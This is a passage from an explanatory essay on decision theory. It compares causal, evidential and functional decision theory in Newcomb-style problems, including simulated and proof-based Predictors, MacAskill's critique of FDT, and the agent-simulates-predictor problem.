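CDT endorses the best policy, as the theorem requires, but it also endorses the worst one available. Dorothea is unlikely to keep cooperating with probability 0.36 for long. If she expects to cooperate slightly more often than that, cooperating becomes the better act, and if slightly less often, defecting does. Always defecting is stable, since an agent that expects to defect has a positive reason to do so. CDT permits Dorothea to reach 2.19 but gives her no reason to expect that she will follow the policy that achieves it. An agent that wants the best policy still has to compare whole policies ex ante, the calculation that the self-locating beliefs were supposed to replace.

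### Which forecasts can be modelled this way

Theodora's rule was convenient because three simulations reproduce it exactly. In general, a process that uses *N* simulations produces a list of *N* simulated choices and responds to each possible list in a fixed way. The probability of each list is a product of the agent's probabilities for its acts, so the probability of each forecast is a sum of such products with no negative weights. Cooper and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient. An exact model with *N* simulations exists if and only if the probability of each forecast can be written as a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, of degree at most *N*, with no negative coefficients.

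F(*p*) has a negative coefficient as written above, but it can be rewritten using both *p* and 1 − *p*:

(5/6)*p*³ + (5/2)*p*²(1 − *p*) + (1/2)*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1/6)(1 − *p*)³.

Some polynomials can't be rewritten like this. Suppose a Predictor fills the box with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*). It never fills the box for an agent that always two-boxes, and always fills it for an agent that tosses a fair coin. But in any finite set of simulations, the coin-tosser might two-box every time. The Predictor would then have the same evidence as it has about the committed two-boxer and would have to leave the box empty, so it couldn't guarantee filling the box for the coin-tosser.

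If no exact model exists, a large enough number of simulations can approximate any forecast that depends continuously on the agent's probabilities. In a second version of the twin case, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, so she cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on both wakings with the same probability, so her chance of cooperating on each waking is the square root of 0.8*p* + 0.1, which is not a polynomial. In the approximate model, Theodora runs many simulations and applies the square-root rule to the share that cooperate. Once there are enough simulations, CDT endorses only cooperating with certainty. This is also the ex ante best policy, since Dorothea's expected payoff rises from 2.1 when *p* is 0 to 2.9 when *p* is 1.

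A suitably odd approximation can make almost any policy appear justified, though this example doesn't show it. A curve can stay very close to the true forecast and still have many tiny ripples, each with a flat point that CDT endorses. The ex ante best policies are better justified, because every sequence of increasingly close approximations has endorsed policies that approach them.

Cooper and colleagues also propose Generalised Generalised Thirding, a rule that needs no simulations. It applies whenever the forecast is differentiable, meaning that it changes at a well-defined rate as the agent's policy changes. The agent weights each position by the expected number of times it occurs, as before, and also by how strongly the choice made there responds to small changes in the agent's policy. CDT then endorses every ex ante best policy. For the medicated twins, one version of the rule gives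 Dorothea a credence of 1/6 in being herself and 5/6 in being Theodora on one of her wakings. Cooperating loses her 2 in the first case and gains her 3 × 0.2 in the second, so its overall advantage is 1/6.

### Poisoned wine

These methods fail when the forecast changes abruptly. In Cooper and colleagues' counterexample, the Predictor sends the agent a bottle of wine. The Predictor has poisoned the wine if it predicted that the agent would drink with any positive probability. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy ex ante is never to drink.

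Suppose the agent expects to follow this policy. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe, and it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is somehow the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because it expects the real agent to leave the wine alone whether or not it is poisoned. So if the agent gives any credence to being the real agent, CDT recommends drinking and therefore cannot endorse the best policy.

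Changing the agent's self-locating beliefs doesn't help, provided that they meet two modest conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that has a chance of existing, and must think that if it is that copy, choosing an act makes the copy more likely to perform it. Second, it must give no credence to situations that have no chance of arising under its policy. Without the second condition, the agent could worry that the wine was already poisoned, but it would then be giving credence to a poisoning that it knows its own policy rules out.

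The example requires a Predictor that can detect any positive probability of drinking, and no finite number of simulated choices would be enough for that. If the Predictor ran 100 simulations and poisoned the wine if any of them drank, the best policy would be to drink with a probability of about 1 in 20,000, and CDT with generalised thirding would endorse it. A Predictor that needs to tell a probability of one in a billion from zero has to examine how the agent decides, not just what it does in trials.

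A second limit is that Cooper and colleagues assume the agent and its copies randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and the Predictor simulates it and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take. If the simulation takes neither, the Predictor chooses a box at random. An agent that randomises independently of its simulation gains 50 cents on average by tossing a coin to pick a box. But if the real and simulated coins always land the same way, the box it picks is always empty, so the best policy is to take neither. CDT can't endorse that policy, because whatever the agent believes about the simulation, at least one box seems to have an even chance or better of holding $3.

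### Identifying with a forecast that is not a simulation

The absent-minded driver actually passes through both intersections, and Beauty actually wakes twice. But Theodora is another woman making her own decision, and no simulations of Dorothea exist, so Dorothea needs a reason to believe that she is probably one. Cooper and colleagues' suggestion about treating things that act alike as exact copies offers one such reason. If only behaviour or function matters, an agent might also identify with a forecast that is certain to match its act, even if the Predictor didn't simulate anyone.

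But the imagined simulations don't determine a particular credence. A thirder facing a 75 per cent Predictor has a credence of 1/3 in being simulated if the Predictor tosses a coin, and 1/2 if it always simulates and sometimes acts against the result. Dorothea's 6/7 becomes 8/9 if Theodora runs a fourth simulation each time and ignores it. In the medicated version, her credence in being part of Theodora's decision can be 2/3, 5/6 or almost 1, depending on the method. Cooper and colleagues show that CDT endorses the same policies whichever of these models the agent adopts. This makes their mathematical result more robust, but it also suggests that the credences aren't beliefs about anything in Dorothea's world, since Theodora doesn't actually run any simulations.

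Cooper and colleagues require that self-locating beliefs not depend on the payoffs, so an agent can't decide that it is probably a simulation because this would justify the act it wants to perform. But they base these beliefs on the correlation between the agent's policy and the forecast, which is the same information that EDT uses. A causal theorist who never accepted this correlation as a reason to one-box is unlikely to accept it as a reason to believe that one is a forecast.

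An agent that doesn't know the Predictor's method has less need of this extension, because with the standard prizes CDT favours one-boxing even if the agent only slightly suspects that it is being simulated. The agent has to decide whether to identify with the forecast only if it is almost certain that nothing is simulating it.

That agent also has to decide which of the things linked to its policy it might be. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave open what mechanism makes the link, and they include predictions based on genes. The lesion that affects how people decide is linked to Susan's policy in much the same way. If she treated it as she is supposed to treat a forecast, she would give some credence to being the process that determines whether she has the lesion, and CDT could then recommend that she stop smoking to prevent it. She could exclude the lesion by identifying only with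 things that are certain to act as she does, but that would also exclude Theodora, who follows a different rule from Dorothea's, and any Predictor that is right only three times in four.

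## Prediction by reasoning about the agent's decision procedure

Susan needs a way to tell which of the things correlated with her choice she should treat as depending on it. FDT gives her a way that doesn't involve self-locating beliefs. An agent that follows FDT asks what would be different if its decision procedure had a different output. If the Predictor made its forecast by working out that output, the forecast would be different too. The Predictor could work out the output by running a copy of the agent, or reach the same answer by reasoning about the procedure without running it.

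### Running a program and proving what it returns

Suppose the agent is this short program:

```
agent():
    n = 1
    repeat 1,000,000,000 times:
        n = n × 3
    if n is odd, return "one-box"
    otherwise, return "two-box"
```

One Predictor runs agent() through a billion multiplications, which leave *n* with about 477 million digits, and gets the output "one-box". Another Predictor only reads the code. It notes that *n* starts odd and that three times an odd number is odd, so *n* must still be odd when the loop ends, and the program must return "one-box". This Predictor never computes *n*, and its proof would be just as short if the loop ran a trillion times.

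Many programs have no property like the oddness of *n* that makes their output easy to prove, and proving what they return may take as many steps as running them. A Predictor that relies on proofs therefore needs a rule for when it finds none, such as leaving the box empty. Alan Turing showed that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish, so no Predictor could foresee the output of every possible agent. A Predictor with enough time can still predict any agent that is sure to choose within a known limit, by running it.

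The same contrast appears in program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other players' code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies programs that run their opponents' code. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that act the same way, and the paper describes them as more practical than programs that rely on proofs. A Predictor with a limited search for proofs may treat two one-boxers differently, since it might find a proof about one and miss the proof about another whose code is more complicated.

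The Predictor's method matters to an agent that follows CDT. If the Predictor simulates the agent's deliberation, the agent has a causal reason to one-box, because it may be the simulation, whose choice determines the forecast. If the Predictor only proves what the agent's procedure returns, and such reasoning doesn't amount to simulating the agent, then no copy of the agent is deliberating. An agent that knows this can be sure that it is the real one, so CDT recommends two-boxing unless the agent is willing to identify with the forecast itself. EDT recommends one-boxing against both Predictors if the agent doesn't already know the forecast.

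### Logical dependence

FDT also recommends one-boxing against both, because each forecast depends logically on the agent's procedure. Logical dependence links two processes because they compute the same function, whether or not either causes the other. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) calls this "subjunctive dependence" and illustrates it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other will too, although neither affects the other and their designs may differ.

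Calculators on Earth have a shared history, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this common cause isn't needed to explain why they agree. Humans and aliens on different sides of the universe could have discovered arithmetic independently, and their calculators would still agree. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, however, that is a coincidence, because the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen green.

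The Predictor takes the place of the second calculator. It can represent the agent's procedure with a mental model or notes on scratch paper, so it doesn't have to be a copy of the agent. Errors in its model weaken the link between its prediction and the agent's choice without removing it, in the same way that the chance of a cosmic ray making one calculator display the wrong number weakens the link between the two displays.

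Yudkowsky and Soares write the two theories in nearly the same form. Let V be the value of the outcome and let do(X = *x*) mean setting a variable X to *x* and updating only what depends on it. Then

CDT chooses the *a* that maximises E(V | do(Act = *a*)),

FDT chooses the *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)).

CDT's formula sets the agent's physical act, while FDT's sets the output of the agent's decision procedure, given the agent's probabilities P, its observations *x* and a graph G that shows what depends on what. In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction both depend on this output. When R is 0.99, FDT therefore gives one-boxing an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as EDT does, but without treating the act as evidence.

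An agent that follows this reasoning can be almost certain that it will one-box, and can conclude that the opaque box is probably full. It should still one-box, because to evaluate two-boxing it considers a scenario in which its procedure outputs "two-box", and in that scenario the Predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. The agent is confident of the million only because it is confident that it will one-box, so it can't assume that the million would still be there if it took both boxes.

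The scenario is strange because a fixed procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the output is "one-box", a world in which it is "two-box" is as impossible as one in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory of how to reason about such impossibilities FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. The comparison helps for an agent that is still deliberating, since it doesn't yet know which output is impossible, but it helps less once the agent is nearly sure what it will do.

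FDT's formula avoids the problem by taking the graph G as given. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They also consider letting the agent imagine that it uses a different decision function. This is possible, but it brings back the original problem, because the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function forecasts as if that function behaved differently.

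Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the paper gives no account of what is probable under an impossible supposition. He suggests that the agent instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given act. This seems to be enough when the Predictor reads the agent's code, because an agent of a different kind would have had different code and received a different forecast. It is less clear that this supposition would make an agent cooperate with an identical twin, since the twin might have stayed the same if the agent had been different.

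### Why a mere correlate does not count

If the agent's procedure returned "two-box", a Predictor that called it would receive that output, and a Predictor that searched for a proof would find a different proof. Under FDT, both predictions therefore depend on the agent's choice. In the smoking case, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but nothing predicts what the agent's decision procedure returns. Yudkowsky and Soares give this case the same stakes as Newcomb's problem, with smoking worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer worth $1,000,000. The lesion gives 99 per cent of its carriers cancer, and only 1 per cent of other people get it. An FDT agent assigns the same probability to cancer whether or not it smokes, so it smokes for the extra $1,000.

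They defend this distinction by asking which commitments a follower of CDT would make. She would bind herself to one-boxing before the Predictor makes its forecast, because that would make the million far more likely. But she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, even before any cancer had spread, because that would not improve her chances. So the two cases differ in a way that matters even by CDT's standards.

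By the same test, a Predictor that relies on statistics belongs with the lesion case. Committing to one-boxing does not change a person's height or birthplace, so Neal's Predictor would make the same forecast. FDT then recommends two-boxing, unless many of the people in the statistics use the same decision procedure as the agent. The theories' verdicts are as follows when the Predictor is reasonably reliable and the agent knows neither the forecast nor how people in its category choose.

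| How the Predictor works | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent's procedure | One-box, if the agent may be the copy and cares about the real agent's winnings | One-box | One-box |
| Proves what the procedure returns | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Uses statistics about similar people | Two-box | One-box | Two-box |

Neal's own answers match FDT's when the Predictor uses statistics or simulates the agent, though his reasoning is different. Their answers differ when the Predictor proves what the agent will do, because Neal's argument for one-boxing requires a simulation with experiences like the agent's.

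### MacAskill's objection

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that FDT is wrong to make its recommendation depend on whether the Predictor runs or represents the agent's algorithm, and that there may be no fact about whether it does. One Predictor in his examples knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Another paints the transparent box green because that is the agent's favourite colour and the agent will struggle not to pick it up. Neither Predictor runs or represents the agent's algorithm, yet each can do better than chance. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting a choice are like this, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. But the intuitive case for one-boxing does not seem to depend on the Predictor's method.

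MacAskill then describes a physical process S, similar to the lesion, that makes people inclined to one-box and also causes money to appear in their opaque boxes. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Suppose instead that S affects the boxes through another agent, who examines S, sees that it will make someone a one-boxer, and puts the money in. Since someone is now making predictions, a follower of FDT would presumably switch to one-boxing. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that the other agent's involvement should matter so much. That agent might barely understand what it was doing, or S might gradually become more complicated until it resembled a Predictor. At some point FDT's recommendation would change from two-boxing to one-boxing. If R is 0.99, one-boxing would go from being $1,000 worse than two-boxing to being $979,000 better.

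MacAskill's deepest objection uses another pair of calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If a minus sign marks a negative number in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If a minus sign marks a positive number in the foreign country, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notations. He holds that the calculators are only two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how someone interprets their outputs. The same would be true of an agent and a Predictor that simulates it. FDT would then recommend one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing under another, and no fact about the world would determine which interpretation to use.

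### Replies to MacAskill

Abram Demski, who works on decision theories of this kind, replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He has some sympathy with the complaint that FDT two-boxes too often, but he doubts that one-boxing is right against very weak methods of prediction. He thinks a problem can be Newcomb-like for EDT without being Newcomb-like for FDT.

He also suggests that the regularity among Scots might involve some logical dependence after all. Suppose a Scot two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10 per cent of Scots read as children. If the Scot's procedure had led to one-boxing, those 10 per cent might have one-boxed too. This could change the forecast if 55 per cent of Scots two-box, because two-boxers would become a 45 per cent minority, but not if 85 per cent do. In Neal's impersonal problem with an R of 0.8, the box's contents would change only if more than 30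 per cent of the population switched with the agent. FDT therefore gives a definite verdict about statistical Predictors if the agent knows how many people share its procedure, but this requires an account of what sharing a procedure means.

Demski responds to the sudden flip by arguing that every theory based on expected value has such thresholds. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse their ranking. A small change in the causal structure can also change what CDT recommends. But the choice between two almost equally good acts matters little, whereas in MacAskill's example the difference in value jumps by $980,000.

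A better answer is that the agent can be uncertain whether the forecast depends on its procedure. Let *d* be its credence that the forecast does, and let R again be 0.99. FDT's advantage for one-boxing is then

*d* × $979,000 − (1 − *d*) × $1,000,

which rises steadily with *d* and is positive once *d* exceeds about 0.1 per cent. An agent that comes to suspect, little by little, that S involves a Predictor would see no sudden jump in value. But this works only if there is a fact for the agent to be uncertain about, and MacAskill denies that there always is one.

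Demski admits that this indeterminacy is a serious challenge. He points to simplified models in which an FDT-like theory gives exact verdicts, including one whose agents work out what is possible from what they can prove. He also thinks that other views need facts about which computation a physical process is running, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. He adds that CDT also needs someone to supply a causal structure. This comparison is only partly fair because, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, there is a well-developed account of how to discover causal structure but no such account for the other kinds of dependence.

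The foreign calculator seems less of a problem for FDT than MacAskill supposes. If the sum had been different, both displays would have been different, whatever the minus sign means. An FDT agent needs to know whether the box would have been empty if its procedure had returned "two-box". A Predictor whose simulation prints the opposite of every answer, and who allows for this when filling the box, puts the money in for exactly the same agents as a Predictor whose simulation prints answers normally. The notation should therefore make no difference to FDT, although the definition in terms of "the same function" suggests otherwise.

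MacAskill takes the point further, arguing that almost any complicated process can count as running almost any algorithm under a sufficiently contrived interpretation. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's procedure under some interpretation, FDT might imply that the economy would change with the agent's choice. Demski agrees that a successful account must rule this out. Requiring the interpretation to be simple and fixed in advance would exclude the economy, but it would not give a sharp cutoff because simplicity comes in degrees.

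FDT clearly recommends one-boxing when the Predictor calls the agent's program or proves what it returns, and two-boxing when the Predictor knows only that the agent is Scottish and few Scots reason as the agent does. Nozick's being is a less clear case, because its theory of psychology may or may not represent how people weigh the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing. With the standard prizes, an FDT agent will one-box if it gives even a small credence to the theory representing this, but FDT does not yet define exactly what that credence is about.

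Followers of FDT can accept two-boxing against a statistical Predictor, arguing that a commitment to one-boxing would not have changed the forecast. But one-boxers win more on average against that Predictor too, so anyone who two-boxes there can't cite average winnings alone as the reason to one-box elsewhere.

### When the agent can work out the forecast

A Predictor that reasons about the agent may need much less computing power than the agent has. The agent can then run the Predictor's whole procedure and learn the forecast before choosing. Gary Drescher described this situation, now known as the "agent simulates predictor" problem, in 2010. His agent follows Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT. The Predictor cannot run this agent, but it knows the agent's decision theory and computing power.

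The agent begins by simulating the Predictor. Whatever the result, the agent then assigns probability 1 to that forecast whichever act it considers, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better and it takes both boxes. The Predictor can follow this argument without knowing the details of the simulation, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows this, and the agent gets $1,000.

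An agent too weak to simulate the Predictor would still have treated the forecast as depending on its choice. It would have one-boxed, which the Predictor could also have foreseen, and won $1 million. The stronger agent makes no mistake in its calculations and the Predictor's forecast is correct, but the agent's extra computing power leaves it $999,000 worse off.

The Predictor can forecast an agent that is simulating it without simulating the agent in return. It draws a general conclusion about what such an agent does once it knows the forecast. This avoids circularity, because if each had to simulate the other, neither would ever finish.

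*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar effect in a game without boxes. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars; otherwise, neither receives anything. A human who has heard that UDT is a very powerful predictor writes 9, reasoning that UDT will foresee this and respond with 1. UDT does so, and the human gets $9 while UDT, the better predictor, gets $1. The human couldn't have predicted UDT's move by simulating it, and only needed to know that UDT would adapt to the human's choice.

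### Proof limits and oracles

Vladimir Slepnev restated Drescher's problem in 2011 using programs that search for proofs. In a simple version, the Predictor checks every proof up to a certain length and fills the opaque box only if it finds one showing that the agent one-boxes. The agent can check much longer proofs. It looks first for a proof that one of its acts would bring $1,001,000, then for a proof that one would bring $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. It performs the act in the first proof it finds. Because the Predictor's search is limited, the agent can always work through that search and establish its result.

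Suppose the Predictor found a proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent could then prove that the box was full and that two-boxing would therefore bring $1,001,000. It would take both boxes, which would make the Predictor's theorem false. So if the axioms prove only truths, the Predictor finds no such proof and leaves the box empty. The agent can prove this too. It finds no proof that either act would bring a million or more, since acting on such a proof would make its conclusion false, so it acts on the proof that two-boxing brings $1,000.

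A weaker agent can do better in this version. Suppose its search is so short that a complete record of it would fit within the Predictor's limit. The agent can reason that if it one-boxes, the record of its search will be a proof that it one-boxes, and the Predictor will find that proof and fill the box. If the agent finds this argument within its own limit, it has a proof that one-boxing brings $1,000,000, so it one-boxes and receives the money. It does this knowing only what the forecast would be if it one-boxed, without having learned the actual forecast.

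*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* replaces the limits on length with imaginary devices called oracles, an idea the post credits to Jessica Taylor. A halting oracle can tell whether any program ever finishes, and so whether any statement has a proof in a chosen set of axioms. A second-level oracle can answer the same questions about programs that consult a halting oracle. The construction separates computing power from the strength of the axioms. The side with the stronger oracle reasons from the axioms of arithmetic plus some further truths that a halting oracle could supply. The side with the weaker oracle reasons from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that the first side's conclusions are true.

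| | Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts Predictor | Stronger axioms, weaker oracle | Weaker axioms, stronger oracle | Agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates Predictor | Weaker axioms, stronger oracle | Stronger axioms, weaker oracle | Agent two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

When the agent has the stronger axioms, it cannot compute the forecast but can prove that the forecast will be right. This implies that one-boxing brings $1,000,000, and since no proof shows a higher payoff, the agent one-boxes. When the Predictor has the stronger axioms, it can prove that the agent will two-box whether the forecast is "one-box" or "two-box", so it leaves the box empty.

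The oracles simplify the proofs and show when an agent of this kind succeeds, but the agent that can compute the forecast gets no help from them and needs a different way of deciding.

### Choosing before calculating

The usual proposal is that the agent should choose a policy before it works out the forecast. It thinks briefly, while the forecast still seems to depend on what it does, and picks a rule for using whatever it calculates later, such as "one-box whatever the simulation shows". If the Predictor can follow this short first stage, it can foresee that the agent will one-box, so it fills the opaque box. Demski developed an approach of this kind in the post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*.

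FDT already has part of what this requires. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent compares policies, which assign an act to each possible observation. But the agent in Drescher's problem observes nothing new and learns the forecast only by calculating. To benefit from choosing a policy, it has to treat the results of its own calculations like observations, and judge its response to them as if it did not yet have them.

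Deciding how long the first stage should last is difficult. If the agent thinks for too long, it may work out the forecast before choosing a policy, and will then two-box. If it stops too soon, it may not understand the problem well enough to choose a good policy. The right length depends on the Predictor's abilities, which the agent may need to investigate before it knows when to stop. Setting a limit in advance works for a particular Predictor but doesn't explain why that limit is the rational one.

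The agent cannot always avoid simulating the Predictor. Someone might also pay it to report the Predictor's forecast. It would then have to run the simulation to earn that money, while keeping the result from affecting its choice of boxes. A policy chosen early enough allows this, but an agent with a simple rule against simulating Predictors would forfeit the second payment.

### Whether the problem is fair

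Some decision problems are designed to punish good reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a Predictor that rewards exactly those agents that always choose the alphabetically first option. Every sensible theory does badly there, but that doesn't count against the theories. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. MacAskill objects that they cannot define this class precisely, so their claim that FDT does best in fair problems is weak.

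Slepnev's version does not quite meet their description. The Predictor fills the box only if it finds a short enough proof, so two agents that both one-box can receive different amounts if one is harder to analyse. Simulation would avoid this, but the Predictor is too weak to simulate the agent. But Yudkowsky and Soares write that to win the million an agent only has to "predictably take one box". An agent that wants the money has a reason to make its choice easy to prove, as the policy approach does.

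One could also argue that the stronger agent has no good reason to trust the Predictor. In one version with a proof limit instead of oracles, the agent reasons from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic and the Predictor from ZFC. The agent's axioms do not imply that ZFC is consistent, so perhaps the agent is right to ignore the possibility that the forecast depends on its choice. This argument defends two-boxing for an agent that knows only its axioms. But an agent that had also seen the Predictor succeed many times with agents like itself would have empirical evidence that the forecast was reliable, yet it would still two-box after computing the forecast.

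The Predictor's reliability, however, partly depends on what the stronger agent chooses to do. An agent that can compute the forecast can also do the opposite, which would make any forecast wrong. The Predictor can therefore be highly reliable only for agents that do not use their computing power this way. An agent that did would get nothing, because the Predictor would find no proof that it one-boxes and would leave the opaque box empty, and the agent would then defy the implied forecast of two-boxing by taking only that box.

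How much the problem counts against a theory also depends on what counts as performing well, which Sjölander complains that decision theorists often leave undefined. He cites a 2020 paper in which Levinstein and Soares say that EDT "gets these cases right", referring to Newcomb's problem and another case, without giving a measure of success. If the measure is the money a program receives when this Predictor examines it, a program consisting only of the line "return one-box" beats the most powerful reasoner in Drescher's problem. If the measure is the quality of the choice given everything the agent has worked out, that program does worse, because an agent that knows what the opaque box contains gains $1,000 by taking both. An agent that chose its policy first gets the million, but only by leaving the $1,000 behind after its own simulation has shown that the opaque box is full.

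## Whether an accurate predictor must simulate the agent

A follower of CDT has a reason to one-box if the Predictor may be simulating it, but usually not if the Predictor relies on statistics or a proof. So what CDT recommends when facing a nearly perfect Predictor depends on how such a Predictor could work. Nobody in this debate denies that simulation is one way to predict a choice. It is more controversial to claim that near-perfect accuracy requires simulation, and even more so to claim that any process that reliably gets the agent's answer counts as simulating the agent.

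### The case that high accuracy requires simulation

Neal argues that only simulation could make a Predictor nearly perfect. A statistical Predictor can improve by recording more attributes if it has data on enough similar people to estimate how those attributes affect choices. But if the attributes include the strengths of individual connections between brain cells, each person differs greatly from everyone in the data. The Predictor then needs to know how a brain turns such details into a choice. Neal thinks it has to use them to simulate the person's thoughts to reach a reliability of 0.9999.

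The difficult cases are people whose thoughts could lead them to either choice. An old memory may surface while they deliberate, or a pencil may break during a calculation, and statistics about other people can't account for such accidents. Neal (2006) adds that people strongly feel that any part of their memories could affect what they do. Many acts are still easy to predict, but he assumes that for at least some people this choice is not.

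Neal reports that Scott Aaronson calls Newcomb's problem "you-complete", borrowing a term from computational complexity theory. A problem is complete for a class if anyone who could solve it efficiently could also solve every other problem in the class. An agent can base its choice on any fact about itself, such as the number of letters in a name it remembers. A Predictor that could foresee the choice whichever fact the agent used could answer any question about the agent, so Aaronson infers that the Predictor must contain a full copy of the agent.

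This shows what a Predictor would need to handle every rule an agent might adopt. To predict one agent, it needs only the facts on which that agent's choice depends. If a woman lets the digits of her phone number decide, anyone who knows her rule and her number can predict her choice with a little arithmetic. Foreseeing that she will settle on this rule is harder, and may well require following her thoughts.

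In 2006, Neal argued that those who regard Newcomb's problem as a genuine paradox should give "at least a hint" of how a Predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation.

### Accurate forecasts without a simulation

One such hint is that many people have stable dispositions. Suppose that 98 per cent of participants settled on an answer years ago, half of them on each side, and that the other 2 per cent waver and in effect toss a coin. A Predictor that learns the settled views from people's friends or publications, and guesses about the rest, is right 99 per cent of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers without simulating anyone. Reaching 99.99 per cent in the same way would require that no more than 0.02 per cent of participants waver, so Neal's argument is strongest at the very highest accuracies.

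But this Predictor may not give its participants a Newcomb-like problem. A participant who knows how the Predictor works and knows that she is a settled one-boxer can infer that the opaque box is full whatever she does now. One who knows that she wavers can infer that the Predictor guessed. In both cases *r*₁ and *r*₂ add up to 1, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. The two theories disagree only for participants who don't know which group they belong to. If the settled one-boxers acted on this reasoning, they would no longer be settled, and the Predictor would become less accurate.

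The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's view would restore the disagreement. According to Neal, Spohn holds that people have already decided before the prediction, even if they have never considered the question, and that deliberation only reveals their latent view. Participants would then learn their own disposition by choosing, so the choice would be evidence about the forecast. A Predictor that could detect latent views would not have to follow the deliberation that reveals them. Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion. This is surely true of some people, but the Predictor can still be reliable if Spohn is right about most people.

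A population of perfectly rational people would be even easier to predict. They would all make the rational choice, so a Predictor that knew which choice that was could forecast everyone's choice without examining anybody. Neal excludes this case because a proper Newcomb's problem needs people who make each choice. There would also be no record of how the Predictor treats people who choose the other way, and EDT's calculation needs a probability based on that record.

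A Predictor can also improve its accuracy by waiting. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, proposes an experiment based on Benjamin Libet's work on voluntary action. Scalp electrodes can detect electrical activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding. A computer could use this signal to put the million in the box, or leave it empty, before the participant consciously chooses. Libet studied the timing of simple movements, so the experiment also depends on the signal showing which option the person is about to take. If it did, the computer could be very accurate without simulating the person's thinking.

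Neal dismisses an interval of less than half a second as ridiculous, because his participants must have ample time to think after the Predictor fills the boxes. The objection is fair for the standard problem, but it makes his argument depend on how much thinking remains when the Predictor makes its forecast, as well as on the forecast's accuracy.

A predictor can also use a proof. The Predictor that read the tripling program's code knew that its billion multiplications would end in an odd number without performing any of them, because tripling an odd number always gives another odd number. A person's firm conviction might make their choice predictable in the same way, if it survived whatever thoughts came up before they chose, but nobody has a theory of psychology that could prove this about anyone. The example shows that accurate prediction doesn't logically require simulation, but it leaves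 open Neal's claim that only simulation would work on people who waver.

The tripling program also counts against the claim that every reliable process is a simulation, because the proof reaches the program's answer without reproducing any of its steps. A forecast only has to reach the same answer as the agent, so it can be reliable without reproducing each thought that would change the agent's mind. Aaronson comes close to the stronger claim when he defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your behaviour. If "simulation" covers the proof as well, accurate prediction requires simulation by definition. CDT's reason to one-box does not follow from that definition, because it depends on the possibility that the agent deliberating is the one inside the Predictor, and the proof contains no deliberating agent.

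### Physical limits on simulation

If the world obeyed classical physics, an exact simulation would be possible in principle. The Predictor could measure every molecule in the participant's body to any precision, without disturbing it, and calculate what would happen next. In quantum physics, a system's wave function evolves deterministically, but under the no-cloning theorem nobody can copy an unknown wave function and leave the original unchanged. Neal concludes that a perfect simulation of a person is impossible even in principle.

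An imperfect simulation might be good enough if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain that the Predictor can measure without harm. Neal regards this as an empirical question that nobody can yet answer. He guesses that a simulation could create a conscious being quite similar to the participant, but that this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently from some participants. Their decisions might depend on the exact strength or timing of a reaction, so a slight early error could change the result.

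*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* treats whether brains can be predicted as an unsolved scientific question, and finds that known physics and biology are compatible with either answer. In a 1932 lecture, the physicist Niels Bohr had already suggested that tracing the role of single atoms in an animal's organs would kill the animal. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing mentioned Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum indeterminacy makes it impossible, even in theory, to calculate what a brain will do.

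Aaronson asks how good predictions could be if the predictor must not destroy the system it studies. He admits it is unclear what this condition rules out, since a predictor might ask to replace each neuron with an equivalent microchip first. Neal's rules for Newcomb's problem are stricter. The examination must not do participants any real damage or alter their thinking, except in mundane ways, such as by boring them.

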